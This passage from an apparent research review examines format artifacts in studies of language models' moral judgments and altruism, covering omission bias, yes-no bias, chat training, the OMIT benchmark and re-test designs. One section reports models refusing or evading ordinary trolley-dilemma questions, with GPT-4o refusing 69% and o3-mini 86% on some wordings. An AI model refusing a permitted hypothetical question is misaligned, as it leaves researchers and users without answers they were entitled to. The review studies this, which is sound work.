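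Centaur also had extra training but didn't show the biases, so extra training doesn't seem to cause them simply by making a model more rigid. The cause is more likely something specific to training a chatbot, and Maier blames efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. He argues that asking people how much they like a model's responses is not enough to catch such biases. That is plausible, since somebody rating one answer at a time would not see that the model gives the opposite advice when the question is reversed.

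Chat fine-tuning involves several steps, though. Developers typically train the model on examples of good conversations, then on people's preferences between responses, and teach it to refuse some requests along the way. Researchers cannot tell which of these steps matters by comparing the finished chat model with the pretrained one. They would need copies of the model saved between the steps.

#### Whether chat training created the biases or exposed them

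A pretrained model may also show no bias because it doesn't understand the task and answers at random. Such a model would say "yes" half the time to every question, so it would show no omission bias and no yes–no bias, and it would also have no moral views. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that the pretrained model gives sensible and different answers to different dilemmas.

Even if the measured bias grows after chat training, the training may only have made an existing lean easier to see. In Huang's formula, σ((θ ± m)/s), the measured bias depends on both the pull of the wording (m) and how gradually the model switches between answers (s). For example, a model might have no preference on a dilemma apart from the wording (θ = 0), with m = 0.3 both before and after chat training. If s is 1.5 before training, the model chooses a given answer 55% of the time under one wording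 and 45% under the other. If training lowers s to 0.3, those figures become 73% and 27%. The measured bias grows from 10 points to 46 although m hasn't changed.

If chat training creates the lean, developers should look for the examples or ratings that teach it. If training only sharpens the model's answers, the pretrained model already had the lean, and different ratings might not remove it. Measuring the pretrained model's probability of each answer in both wordings, and fitting m and s separately, would help to distinguish the two cases.

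Centaur's lack of omission bias is puzzling because its developers built it to imitate people, who often have this bias. The human bias in these dilemmas may have been too small to detect, or Centaur may not imitate people well outside the experiments it learned from. Other researchers have disputed its developers' claim that it can predict behaviour in any experiment, so its lack of bias is weak evidence about what people would do.

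#### What one family of models cannot show

All three versions come from one pretrained model, and Meta applied one chat-training recipe to it. Repeating the questions thousands of times would measure these three versions very precisely but would still test only one recipe. Meta's choice of examples or its instructions to the people rating answers could have produced the biases, and another company's choices might not produce them.

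The team's own results give some reason to think that the effects of chat training depend on how it is done. If the preprint was right about GPT-4o in Study 2, chat training does not always make a model lean towards "no" on moral dilemmas. The newer models Huang tested have all been through chat training, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, leaned towards "yes" in some of his settings. Chat training may therefore introduce the biases, while the details of the training may determine their direction and size.

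The paper's significance statement claims only "some evidence" that fine-tuning for chatbots induces the biases. That caution seems right to me for a clean comparison within one model family, though Maier's comments in the press are more confident.

### The altruism gap missed these tests

The team seems to have reworded only the moral dilemmas, not the nine collective action problems. The reworded questions that Huang took from the study all concern moral dilemmas. Lee and colleagues also describe the paired vignettes as conflicts between cost–benefit reasoning and moral rules, which doesn't fit a collective action problem such as saving water.

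Study 4 doesn't fill the hole either, since its reported results cover only the two biases. Here is how the three findings compare:

| | Omission bias | Yes–no bias | Altruism gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded stories (Study 2) | Found again | Found | Not tested |
| Everyday dilemmas (Study 3) | Found again | Found again | No rate reported |
| Before and after chat training (Study 4) | Only after | Only after | Not tested |
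| Preregistered test | Yes | Yes | No sign of one |

In Study 1, a preference for the word "no" might have explained both the omission bias and the altruism gap. The team then collected new data with changed questions and found the omission bias again, but they did not retest the altruism gap in this way. That gap comes from nine stories, in the only one of the three human studies that the abstract does not mark as preregistered. The researchers suggest that the models' altruism comes from training them to be helpful and avoid harm. Study 4 could have tested this hypothesis but apparently did not.

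This doesn't mean that the gap is an artifact. The later studies allow a rough estimate of how much of it the yes–no bias could explain. Of the four models' leans in Study 3, only the smallest (9.8 points) and the largest (33.7 points) are public, so the average across all four must lie between about 16 and 28 points. Depending on the wording, a lean of that size would raise or lower an undecided model's rate of picking any one option by half as much, or 8 to 14 points.

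If "no" meant doing nothing in all nine collective action problems, removing the models' lean toward "no" would lower their altruism rate from 99% to between 85% and 91% where generosity was the default. It would raise the rate from about 50% to between 58% and 64% where generosity required action. The models would still choose the altruistic option more often than people in both kinds of story, but the difference between the two kinds would shrink from 49 points to between 21 and 33. The remaining difference would have to come from omission bias or from differences between the stories.

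I wouldn't rely much on the exact figures. They hold only if a lean measured on Reddit dilemmas carries over to stories about droughts and jobs and adds the same number of points everywhere. Huang found that wording matters most when a model is nearly undecided and hardly at all when it has a strong preference. An average over many dilemmas could therefore understate the effect on a story where the model is nearly undecided and overstate it on one where the model strongly favours the generous option.

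A direct test would take only 108 prompts, 36 for each of the three versions of Llama to cover the nine stories. If the pretrained model already chose self-sacrifice more often than people did, helpfulness training could not be the whole explanation. If only the chat version did, and in all four versions of each story, that would support the researchers' suggestion. If the chat version was more generous only where "no" or doing nothing was the generous answer, the two biases would be enough to explain the gap.

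## A larger test of omission bias with 218 mirrored scenarios

Cheung and colleagues found that models preferred inaction even after the dilemmas were reworded, but they had at most 13 stories with opposite defaults. With 13 stories, a measured omission bias of 30% has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Lee and colleagues built OMIT, a much larger benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) with 218 scenarios in two versions each. It gives good evidence of how often models prefer inaction across many kinds of story, but it contains very little about altruism.

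### From 680 scenarios to 218

The scenarios come from an older collection, MoralChoice, introduced in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand, ten for each of ten moral rules such as "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "do your duty". They used an OpenAI model to generate 2,000 more in the same style, and after a manual review they had 680. Each describes a situation and two options, neither clearly right.

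Lee and colleagues first identified which of the two options in each scenario amounted to doing nothing, and dropped 19 scenarios where neither clearly did. GPT-5 then rewrote each remaining scenario as two questions with the same two outcomes but opposite defaults. Four of the rewrites were malformed, which left 657 scenarios.

One example in GPT-5's instructions is about an old debt you owe to a relative who is now rich while you are struggling. In one version, you decide whether to start repaying it. In the other, you decide whether to cancel a bank transfer you have already scheduled. The instructions also forbid making the person about to act a boss or commander, because a model might then answer "no" out of obedience.

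Next came a panel of five philosophical personas, all played by GPT-4.1-mini:

- a utilitarian, who looks for the greatest total wellbeing
- a Kantian, who asks whether everyone could follow the same rule
- a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do
- a care ethicist, who gives priority to concrete relationships and dependants
- a contractualist, who looks for a choice that nobody affected could reasonably reject

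Each persona answered both versions of all 657 scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one persona favoured one outcome in both versions and at least one other favoured the opposite outcome in both. They discarded 256 scenarios because all five personas gave the same pair of answers, and another 183 because no two personas were consistently opposed, which left 218.

Lee and colleagues wanted to go beyond the usual conflict between good consequences and moral rules, but only partly succeeded. The utilitarian and the Kantian disagree in 166 of the 218 scenarios, though most scenarios also contain other disagreements.

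### The injured deer

In the first version of the injured-deer scenario, a friend who knows how to put the animal down humanely waits for your word. In the second, the friend will do it unless you stop them. There are four possible pairs of answers:

| "Will you have your friend do it?" | "Will you stop your friend?" | What happens to the deer | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly both times | Frame-consistent |
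| No | Yes | Goes on suffering both times | Frame-consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the first version, dies in the second | Omission-biased |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first version, suffers in the second | Action-biased |

The omission-biased rate is the share of scenarios in which a model answers "no" twice. The action-biased rate is the share in which it answers "yes" twice, and the frame-consistent rate is the share in which it gives one "yes" and one "no". The three rates add up to 100%.

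In some scenarios, it is slightly unfair to call answering "no" to both versions a bias. In the second version of the deer scenario, the friend knows more about injured deer than you do and has apparently decided that this one should die, so you might reasonably defer to them. In the debt scenario, the scheduled transfer means that you have already decided to pay. A respondent who sticks with earlier decisions would answer "no" both times without generally preferring inaction.

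### Results for thirteen models

The main experiment covered eight models, and an appendix added five more. The models could answer only "yes" or "no". They had to give their own decision, so the prompt was neither an emulation prompt nor an advice prompt. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Omission-biased | Action-biased | Frame-consistent |
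|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| **Average of these eight** | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| GLM-4.6 (appendix) | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
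| DeepSeek Chat (appendix) | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (appendix) | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 (appendix) | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o (appendix) | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Ten of the thirteen models answered "no" to both versions of a scenario more often than they answered "yes" to both. The exceptions are Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered "no" to both versions in 13 scenarios and "yes" to both in 19, a difference too small to show a lean either way.

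The omission-biased rate is misleading by itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest rate of the eight main models, but its answers were contradictory in 29% of scenarios, nearly twice as often as Llama 3.1 70B's. Most of these contradictions favoured intervening.

The researchers tested two sizes in three model families, and in each family the larger model had the lower omission-biased rate, by 38 percentage points for Llama, 25 for Gemma and 11 for Qwen. The larger models were also more consistent, so they had not simply replaced one bias with the other. Lee and colleagues decline to call this a scaling law, because the larger and smaller versions may also differ in their training. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, at 6% and 45%, fit the same pattern, although OpenAI has not published their sizes.

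All of these rates depend on the scenarios the personas picked. The eight models averaged 30% on the 218 chosen scenarios, but about 17% on a random 218 drawn from all 657 and about 12% on a random 218 drawn from the rejected scenarios. For the five models in the appendix, the figures were 17%, 8% and 6%. Picking the longest scenarios did not reliably raise the rate, so the personas' disagreement seems to help identify hard dilemmas. Selecting scenarios this way is sensible for finding omission bias, but it roughly doubles the rate compared with a less selective set of moral conflicts.

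### Prompts that helped and prompts that backfired

Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt on the eight main models. The first simply asked the model to think step by step before answering. Another asked it to state a general moral principle in one sentence, without "yes" or "no", and then apply that principle to the question. The other two asked for a tentative answer at the start. One of these went on to request the best case for the opposite answer, and the other had the model imagine the same situation with the default reversed. The averages were:

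| Prompt | Omission-biased | Action-biased | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Argue against a tentative answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the omission-biased rate in all eight models. On average it removed the lean towards inaction, as answering "no" to both versions of a scenario became as common as answering "yes" to both. But the share of contradictory pairs fell only from 36% to 28%. Gemma 3 27B's bias nearly reversed, from 30% omission-biased and 5% action-biased to 4% and 23%.

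Of the 517 pairs that were originally omission-biased, 270 became consistent after step-by-step reasoning, 174 stayed omission-biased and 73 changed to two "yes" answers. But the total number of consistent pairs rose by only about 140, so reasoning must also have made more than 100 previously consistent pairs inconsistent.

Llama 3.1 8B skews the average for stating a principle first. Its omission-bias rate rose from 49% to 90%, while the combined rate for the other seven models fell from 27% to 11%, about the same as with step-by-step reasoning. Small models may be unable to follow the two-stage instruction.

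Asking the models to imagine the reversed default made all eight worse, even though it prompts the comparison that should expose the bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 6% to 68%. Lee and colleagues suggest that both unhelpful prompts make the model commit too early to an answer, often "no", which it then defends in its reasoning. That would explain why the prompts didn't help, but not why they made the models worse, because a model that answers at once also commits without any reasoning. Mentioning what happens "if no one acts" may have drawn attention to doing nothing, but that would not explain the effect of the prompt that asked for the opposite case.

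### Omission bias or the word "no"

As with the deer, "no" means doing nothing in every OMIT scenario, so the omission-biased rate doesn't distinguish a bias against intervening from a bias towards the word "no". The prompt also always mentions "yes" before "no", so a bias towards the last option would have the same effect.

Separating these would take two more questions about the deer in which "yes" means leaving things alone. One could be "Will you hold your friend back?" when the friend is waiting for your word, and the other could be "Will you let your friend go ahead?" when the friend is about to act.

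The prompting results are inconclusive because reasoning also reduces the effect of the answer format. Huang found that reasoning reduced the apparent yes–no bias of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 70 points and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 31.

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its results offer some evidence that the word "no" does not explain the whole effect. In Huang's main experiment, with reasoning switched off, its "no" pairs outnumbered its "yes" pairs by 91 percentage points. He attributes 70 of those points to the word itself and 21 to the option printed last. In OMIT the same surplus is only 17 points, even though omission bias should add to it. Unless the model strongly favors intervention, the word "no" must have had a much weaker effect there.

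One reason may be that OMIT's prompts usually state what will happen under each answer just before asking the question, which could keep a model focused on the outcome. Or the model may have firmer views about these scenarios. Under either explanation, the other models could still lean towards "no", and that lean could account for all of Gemma 3 12B's 54-point surplus.

Choosing contentious scenarios makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. The default and the answer word both have the most influence on a respondent who is almost undecided, so both effects should grow with harder scenarios, as the omission-biased rate did. The paper's conclusion that omission bias is "not merely a surface-level artifact of prompt wording" may be true, but the design cannot show it.

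### What the rates would mean for altruism

The scenarios are not collective action problems. Most were generated from instructions to write a story in which a character must decide whether to break a moral rule, with some detail that makes breaking it tempting. A few involve self-sacrifice. In one handwritten scenario, a gang will kill you unless you shoot an innocent prisoner, but nothing in the story depends on what many people do together.

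OMIT also has no human participants. MoralChoice's annotators recorded which rules each option broke, not which option they would choose. We therefore don't know how often people would show omission bias in these scenarios, so we can't tell whether a model shows it more often than people do. The five personas can't stand in for human participants, because one language model plays all of them.

The method could still be useful for collective action problems if it reported consistently altruistic and consistently selfish answers separately. OMIT combines both kinds of frame-consistent answers into one rate, which makes sense when neither outcome is the right one, but a test of altruism has to distinguish them.

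Suppose that a town is running short of gas in winter. In one version your thermostat stays at 21 degrees unless you turn it down, and the question is "Will you turn it down?" In the other, the gas company will turn it down tonight unless you opt out, and the question is "Will you opt out?" Answering "yes" then "no" is consistently altruistic, and "no" then "yes" is consistently selfish. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 stories like this one:

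| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently altruistic | 50 | 14 |
| Consistently selfish | 14 | 50 |
| Omission-biased (two "no"s) | 30 | 30 |
| Action-biased (two "yes"es) | 6 | 6 |
| Altruism rate when altruism takes an act | 56% | 20% |
| Altruism rate when altruism is the default | 80% | 44% |
| Average altruism rate | 68% | 32% |

Both models would score 30% omission-biased, 6% action-biased and 64% frame-consistent in OMIT. But if people chose the altruistic option half the time, Model 1 would have an altruism gap of plus 18 points and Model 2 a gap of minus 18.

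A model's average altruism rate can differ from 50% by up to half its frame-consistent rate, so the more consistent a model is, the wider the range of altruism rates compatible with its OMIT scores. If Llama 3.1 70B were as consistent on collective action problems as it was in OMIT, its altruism rate could be anything from 8% to 92%. For Gemma 3 12B, which was much less consistent, the range would be 28% to 72%.

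The same arithmetic applies to Study 1, where the four models chose altruism about 50% of the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it was the default. If the two conditions had used versions of the same stories, about half of the pairs would have been consistently altruistic and nearly all the rest omission-biased. That omission-biased rate of almost 50% is similar to Llama 3.1 8B's in OMIT.

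It is very different from GPT-4o's 6%. GPT-4o was also one of the four models in Study 1, where it chose altruism at least 97% of the time when altruism was the default. If its preference for inaction was no stronger there than in OMIT, it should have been almost as altruistic when altruism required action. The other three models' altruism rates would then have had to average only about a third to bring the overall rate down to half.

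That is possible, but there are other explanations. GPT-4o may have a stronger bias toward inaction when its own interests are at stake, or when the prompt asks it for advice. The two studies may also have used different versions of the model. Finally, the stories in which altruism required action may have made a weaker case for altruism, which Study 1 could not rule out.

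## What changing answer labels, scales and wording did to other findings about model judgments

Nobody appears to have rerun the nine collective action problems with a different answer format. Researchers have done this with other questions, including ones about contract clauses and runaway trolleys, and the answers often moved by 15 points or more. A change in format alone could move a measured altruism rate that far.

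### Replacing named options with "yes" and "no"

Braun's questions have right answers, so his data can show which format distorts a model's judgment. He gave five models 7,595 passages, about 3,400 of them in English, and asked about each in five ways. The neutral version named two options. For example, it asked what type of sentence a passage was and told the model to answer "Definition" or "Other". Another version asked whether the sentence defined a term. The remaining three asked whether the model agreed that it did, asked the same thing with the words "don't you agree", and asked whether the model disagreed. All five versions used the same passage and asked for a one-word reply, and Braun sent every question as a separate request.

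These are the English results for three of the versions. The last column gives the rate at which a model would say "no" to the "disagree" question if its answers were consistent with those it gave to the plain yes/no question.

| Model | Picks second named option | "No" to "Is it X?" | "No" to "Do you disagree that it is X?" | "No" to "disagree" if consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 41% | 59% |
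| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 47% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 43% | 37% |

The first two columns of figures describe the same judgment, but the rate is 15 to 41 points higher when the answer is "no" than when it is a named option. For GPT-4o, one of the four models in Cheung and colleagues' first study, the difference was 26 points.

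When a model's answers shift between two formats, the shift alone does not show which format is wrong. One task was to decide whether a contract clause capped a party's liability. When the options were "Cap" and "Uncapped", Llama 3.1 8B answered "Cap" for all but five of about 1,250 clauses, although only half of them contained a cap. Asking for "yes" or "no" raised its accuracy from 50% to 80%, so the "Cap" or "Uncapped" question, supposedly the neutral one, distorted the answers more. Moral dilemmas, such as a vignette about a drought, have no answer key, so accuracy can't show which format distorts the answers more.

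Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement, but the "disagree" question only weakly supports this. He counts more "no" answers there than second-option choices in the neutral version. But "no" to "Do you disagree?" stands for the first option, which most of the models had favoured, so a consistent model would also have said "no" more often. Four of the five said "no" less often than their own yes/no answers implied, perhaps because they partly overlooked the "dis" in "disagree". Only GPT-4o said it more often than consistency required, by 7 points.

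The evidence that models shift towards "no" when a yes/no question replaces named options is stronger, but it covers only English and one wording per version. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

### Yes/no answers compared with ratings

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, compared yes/no answers with ratings of the same 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They gave each of five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3) a survey respondent's profile and asked it to answer as that person. The models judged each statement under the same profiles, usually about 30, in every answer format.

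When the models rated statements on a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the ratings were on the side of support. Support fell to 60.7% when they had to answer "yes" or "no". With digits as the answers, support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when the meanings were swapped. Support was thus lower than on the 0-to-10 scale even when the word "no" was not an option.

This might not be an error, because Lu and colleagues counted every rating above the midpoint as support, and someone who rates a proposal 6 out of 10 could reasonably decline to say that they support it. Their other experiment used a more objective task, judging whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. It also had ratings from eight people for comparison.

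| Format | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Letters K and L, with meanings swapped in half the trials | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

The last two rows mirror each other, and the 36-point difference between them shows a lean towards "no". Their average is 41%, almost the same as the rating scale's result. Replacing the answer words with the letters K and L still produced far fewer positive judgments than the scale did.

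The five models differed a lot, so the close match between the mirrored average and the scale may be partly luck. Still, it is a reason not to treat neutral labels as a complete solution. The models' ratings also showed no systematic bias relative to human ratings, whereas their binary answers were too negative.

Nobody asked the human raters for binary answers, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have shifted too. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say "yes" in a binary format than on a scale. If that holds elsewhere, the same change of format shifts people's and models' answers in opposite directions.

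In questions about altruism, a model that leans against the statement it is given would look selfish if the statement is "I would take shorter showers to save water" and generous if it is "I would keep taking long showers."

### When the option's label decides

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Takemoto gave language models such scenarios and reported that most models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the study in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* and found a flaw in how the original code generated the scenarios.

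Each scenario offered two outcomes labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Choosing Case 1 meant sparing the larger group in about three-quarters of the relevant scenarios, and it meant sparing the pets, the elderly people or the men about as often. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to have strong views about group size, age and sex. The invented naysayer looked altruistic on an unbalanced set of vignettes for the same reason.

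When the labels were changed to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always either chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. After Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, one version of OLMo chose "Case 2" 99% of the time, and most of its apparent preferences were close to zero.

They then tested four models on the same 50,000 scenarios with 16 prompts, eight formats under each of the two sets of labels. Some changes were trivial, such as adding a separator between the instructions and the scenario. Others swapped the labels or the order of the outcomes. One asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving", which arguably changes the question.

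| Model | Answers changed, "Case" labels | Answers changed, "(A)/(B)" labels | Same answer to all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". The result for Llama 2 7B justifies that conclusion, but the results for the largest model are more mixed. Some of the changes in its judgments may be random, because the models ran at a setting that allows answers to vary between runs and the table doesn't show how much they vary when the same prompt is repeated.

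Llama 3.1 70B was also much more consistent on some questions than others. Oh and Demberg took scenarios that differed in only one respect and counted how often three prompts did not all produce the same answer. Random guessing would give inconsistent answers 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did so 70% of the time when the choice was between men and women, but only 22% when it was between more and fewer lives and 16% between humans and pets. It seems to have had preferences about lives and species but almost none about sex.

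A control task also shows that the larger models understood the format. When one option killed people and the other killed nobody, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with letter labels. But printing "(B)" before "(A)" reduced its accuracy from 98% to 79%, so an unfamiliar layout can cause mistakes even on an easy question.

### When the question triggers a refusal

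Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, gave more utilitarian answers to trolley dilemmas than GPT-4o, which does not. Himmelreich tested this claim in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), using four OpenAI models because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. In their prompt, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl wrote "You know the Trolley Problem" without describing the dilemma, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested "Yes or No" and the number of deaths.

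Himmelreich used that prompt and three variants, collecting 100 answers for each combination of model, prompt and dilemma. One variant swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", another described the scenario in full, and the last asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". He also tested the footbridge dilemma, in which saving several people requires pushing someone to their death. The share of "yes" answers, which favour saving the larger number, was:

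| Model | Lever: original | Lever: described | Lever: "permissible" | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

Swapping the order of "Yes" and "No" moved these rates by at most 12 points. GPT-4o's 14% rate on the original lever question was mostly due to refusals and evasive replies, which made up 69% of its answers. When the prompt described the scenario, GPT-4o said "yes" every time. The original lever result therefore came from GPT-4o's tendency to avoid answering a request for advice, not from a moral objection to pulling the lever.

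The footbridge finding held in part. Both reasoning models favoured pushing far more often than the other two when the prompt described the scenario, but GPT-4o mini favoured it most under the "permissible" wording. On the original wording, o3-mini refused 86% of the time, which hid most of the difference.

GPT-4o mini's perfect score on the lever case is also doubtful, because Himmelreich notes that it kept answering "yes" even when he reversed what "yes" and "no" meant. "Is it permissible?" is also a different question from "Should I?", because both pulling the lever and leaving it alone might be permissible. That difference in meaning could explain the jump from 7% to 92% on the footbridge case.

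GPT-4o also said "yes" to the original lever question 30% of the time on March 5, 2026 but 14% nine days later, although the prompt and the model version were identical. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters.

Refusals matter for the altruism gap because Cheung and colleagues used advice prompts too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", also found that changing how researchers asked for the verdict flipped more verdicts than rewriting the story did.

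### Current models lean in both directions

Evidence from 2026 shows that models do not all lean towards "no" by the same amount, so researchers cannot correct for the lean by subtracting a fixed number. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 logic questions, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. For each model, they subtracted accuracy on questions whose right answer was "no" from accuracy on those whose right answer was "yes". A model that always says "yes" scores +100 points, and one that always says "no" scores −100.

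Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". Claude Opus 4.7 scored −25, GPT-5.4 mini −34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 +10 and DeepSeek-R1 32B +73. The direction varied even within the Qwen 3 family, whose six sizes scored, from smallest to largest, +84, +53, −57, +28, −39 and −17. Only nine models did better than chance on the type of question they found harder.

A model's lean on one task may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4 mini leaned strongly towards "no" on these logic questions, but on Huang's moral dilemmas it leaned towards "yes" by 1 to 19 points, depending on how much reasoning he requested.

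*RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "no" in all the models it tested on yes/no datasets. Models with instruction training, which teaches them to follow requests, gave more balanced answers than versions without it. Cheung and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 3.1, where only the chat version leaned towards "no". Both results may be right, since the tasks and prompts differed. But chat training does not seem to make every model more biased on every kind of question.

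Huang also found that a model can favor the "yes" option even when letters replace "yes" and "no". He asked models whether they approved of an action and told them to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, then varied the letters, their order and the question. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning set to none, chose whichever letter meant "yes" 71% of the time, although its ordinary yes/no answers had shown almost no lean. When Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two differently worded questions, the preference became too small to distinguish from zero.

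### What a fair re-test would copy

A re-test could avoid this last problem by labeling the actions with letters. For the job story, the options would be "A. Stay in the job" and "B. Resign", with no "yes" anywhere. The researchers would then swap the two actions, so that "A" meant resigning. Swapping the actions instead of the letters keeps "A" before "B", which avoids the layout that confused Llama 3.1 70B.

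*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presented pairs of moral wrongs in both orders, which it describes as standard practice. Two versions are enough to cancel a model's preference for a letter or a position, but not to distinguish one preference from the other.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) is a good template for the rest of the design. Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models each scenario in three question forms and two orders, repeated each combination 10 times, and averaged the 60 answers. Using this method for nine collective action problems with two defaults each would take 1,080 answers per model.

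A re-test would have to use wordings that mean the same thing. Sauter and Schirmer also added morally relevant details, such as making the person in danger a relative instead of a stranger. These mostly moved models' choices by 5 to 15 points towards breaking a rule, and people's choices by 8 to 12 points. In the job story, mentioning that your replacement would be less competent could have a similar effect, which should not be averaged away as a quirk of wording. A re-test should also treat "Would you stay?", "Should you stay?" and "Is it permissible to resign?" as separate questions, because a person could answer them differently without contradiction.

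Ratings would provide a check without a forced choice. Huang had models rate the acceptability of each course of action in 24 ways, varying the scale, its direction and the wording. On a range from −1 to 1, the typical spread between equivalent forms was 0.10 to 0.21, whereas changing the wording of a yes/no question moved one model by 0.91. Ratings can have a format bias too. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reversed the numbers on a six-point scale and sometimes got different scores. It averaged the scores from both directions but did not claim that the average was closer to the truth.

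Huang's simplest remedy was to have the models answer in their own words and a separate model classify the replies. Two classifiers from different companies agreed 99.3% of the time. The models chose a single course of action in 97.5% of replies, and their choices correlated strongly with their ratings (median correlation of 0.87).

Human participants would need to see the same formats as the models. Comparing a model's average across balanced formats with people's answers to a single yes/no question would remove the format effect from the model's answers but not from people's. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey of 132 people, each participant saw one version of each scenario, which also prevents people from noticing the manipulation and trying to be consistent.

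### Which artifacts could raise an altruism score

Some of these format effects are much more likely than others to inflate an altruism score. Applied to the job story and others like it, they sort as follows:

| Format effect | When it would raise the altruism score | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean towards "yes" or "no" | That word is usually the generous answer | Mirrored pairs |
| Lean towards a letter or position | The generous option usually has it | Swap the actions |
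| Lean against the statement | The statements are usually selfish | Balance the statements |
| Refusals | The model refuses more often when it would have chosen selfishly | Report refusals and try other wordings |
| Sensitivity to punctuation or separators | Rarely, as it seems unrelated to generosity | Average over many prompts |
| Random variation between runs | Only when the true rate is below 50% | Repeat the question |

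Researchers often discard refusals, so their effect on the results is easy to miss. Suppose a model would choose the generous option in 60 of 100 answers and the selfish one in 40, but refuses to answer in half of the selfish cases. Of the 80 remaining answers, 75% are generous, so the measured altruism rate is 15 points higher even though the model's preferences haven't changed.

Random answers can also make a model look more altruistic than people. A model that answered at random would make the altruistic choice half the time, so if only 30% of people made that choice, the model would appear 20 percentage points more altruistic. In Cheung and colleagues' first study, people chose altruism about half the time, so random answers alone would have produced no gap. They also could not have produced the models' 99.25% rate when altruism was the default, because noise pulls a rate towards 50%.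 They could, however, have contributed to the models' rate of about half when altruism required an act.

Balancing the format would not remove omission bias, so researchers would still need a second version of each story with the opposite default.

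## Self-sacrifice measured by agreement scales, forced choices and self-ratings

If a tendency to answer "no" produced the altruism gap, the gap should disappear when models answer in a format other than "yes" or "no". Researchers have measured related attitudes through ratings of agreement, choices between two lettered options, and models' ratings of their own generosity. None of these studies used Cheung and colleagues' nine stories, so their results can show whether models favour self-sacrifice in general but not whether the original gap persists when the format changes.

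### Five statements about what people owe each other

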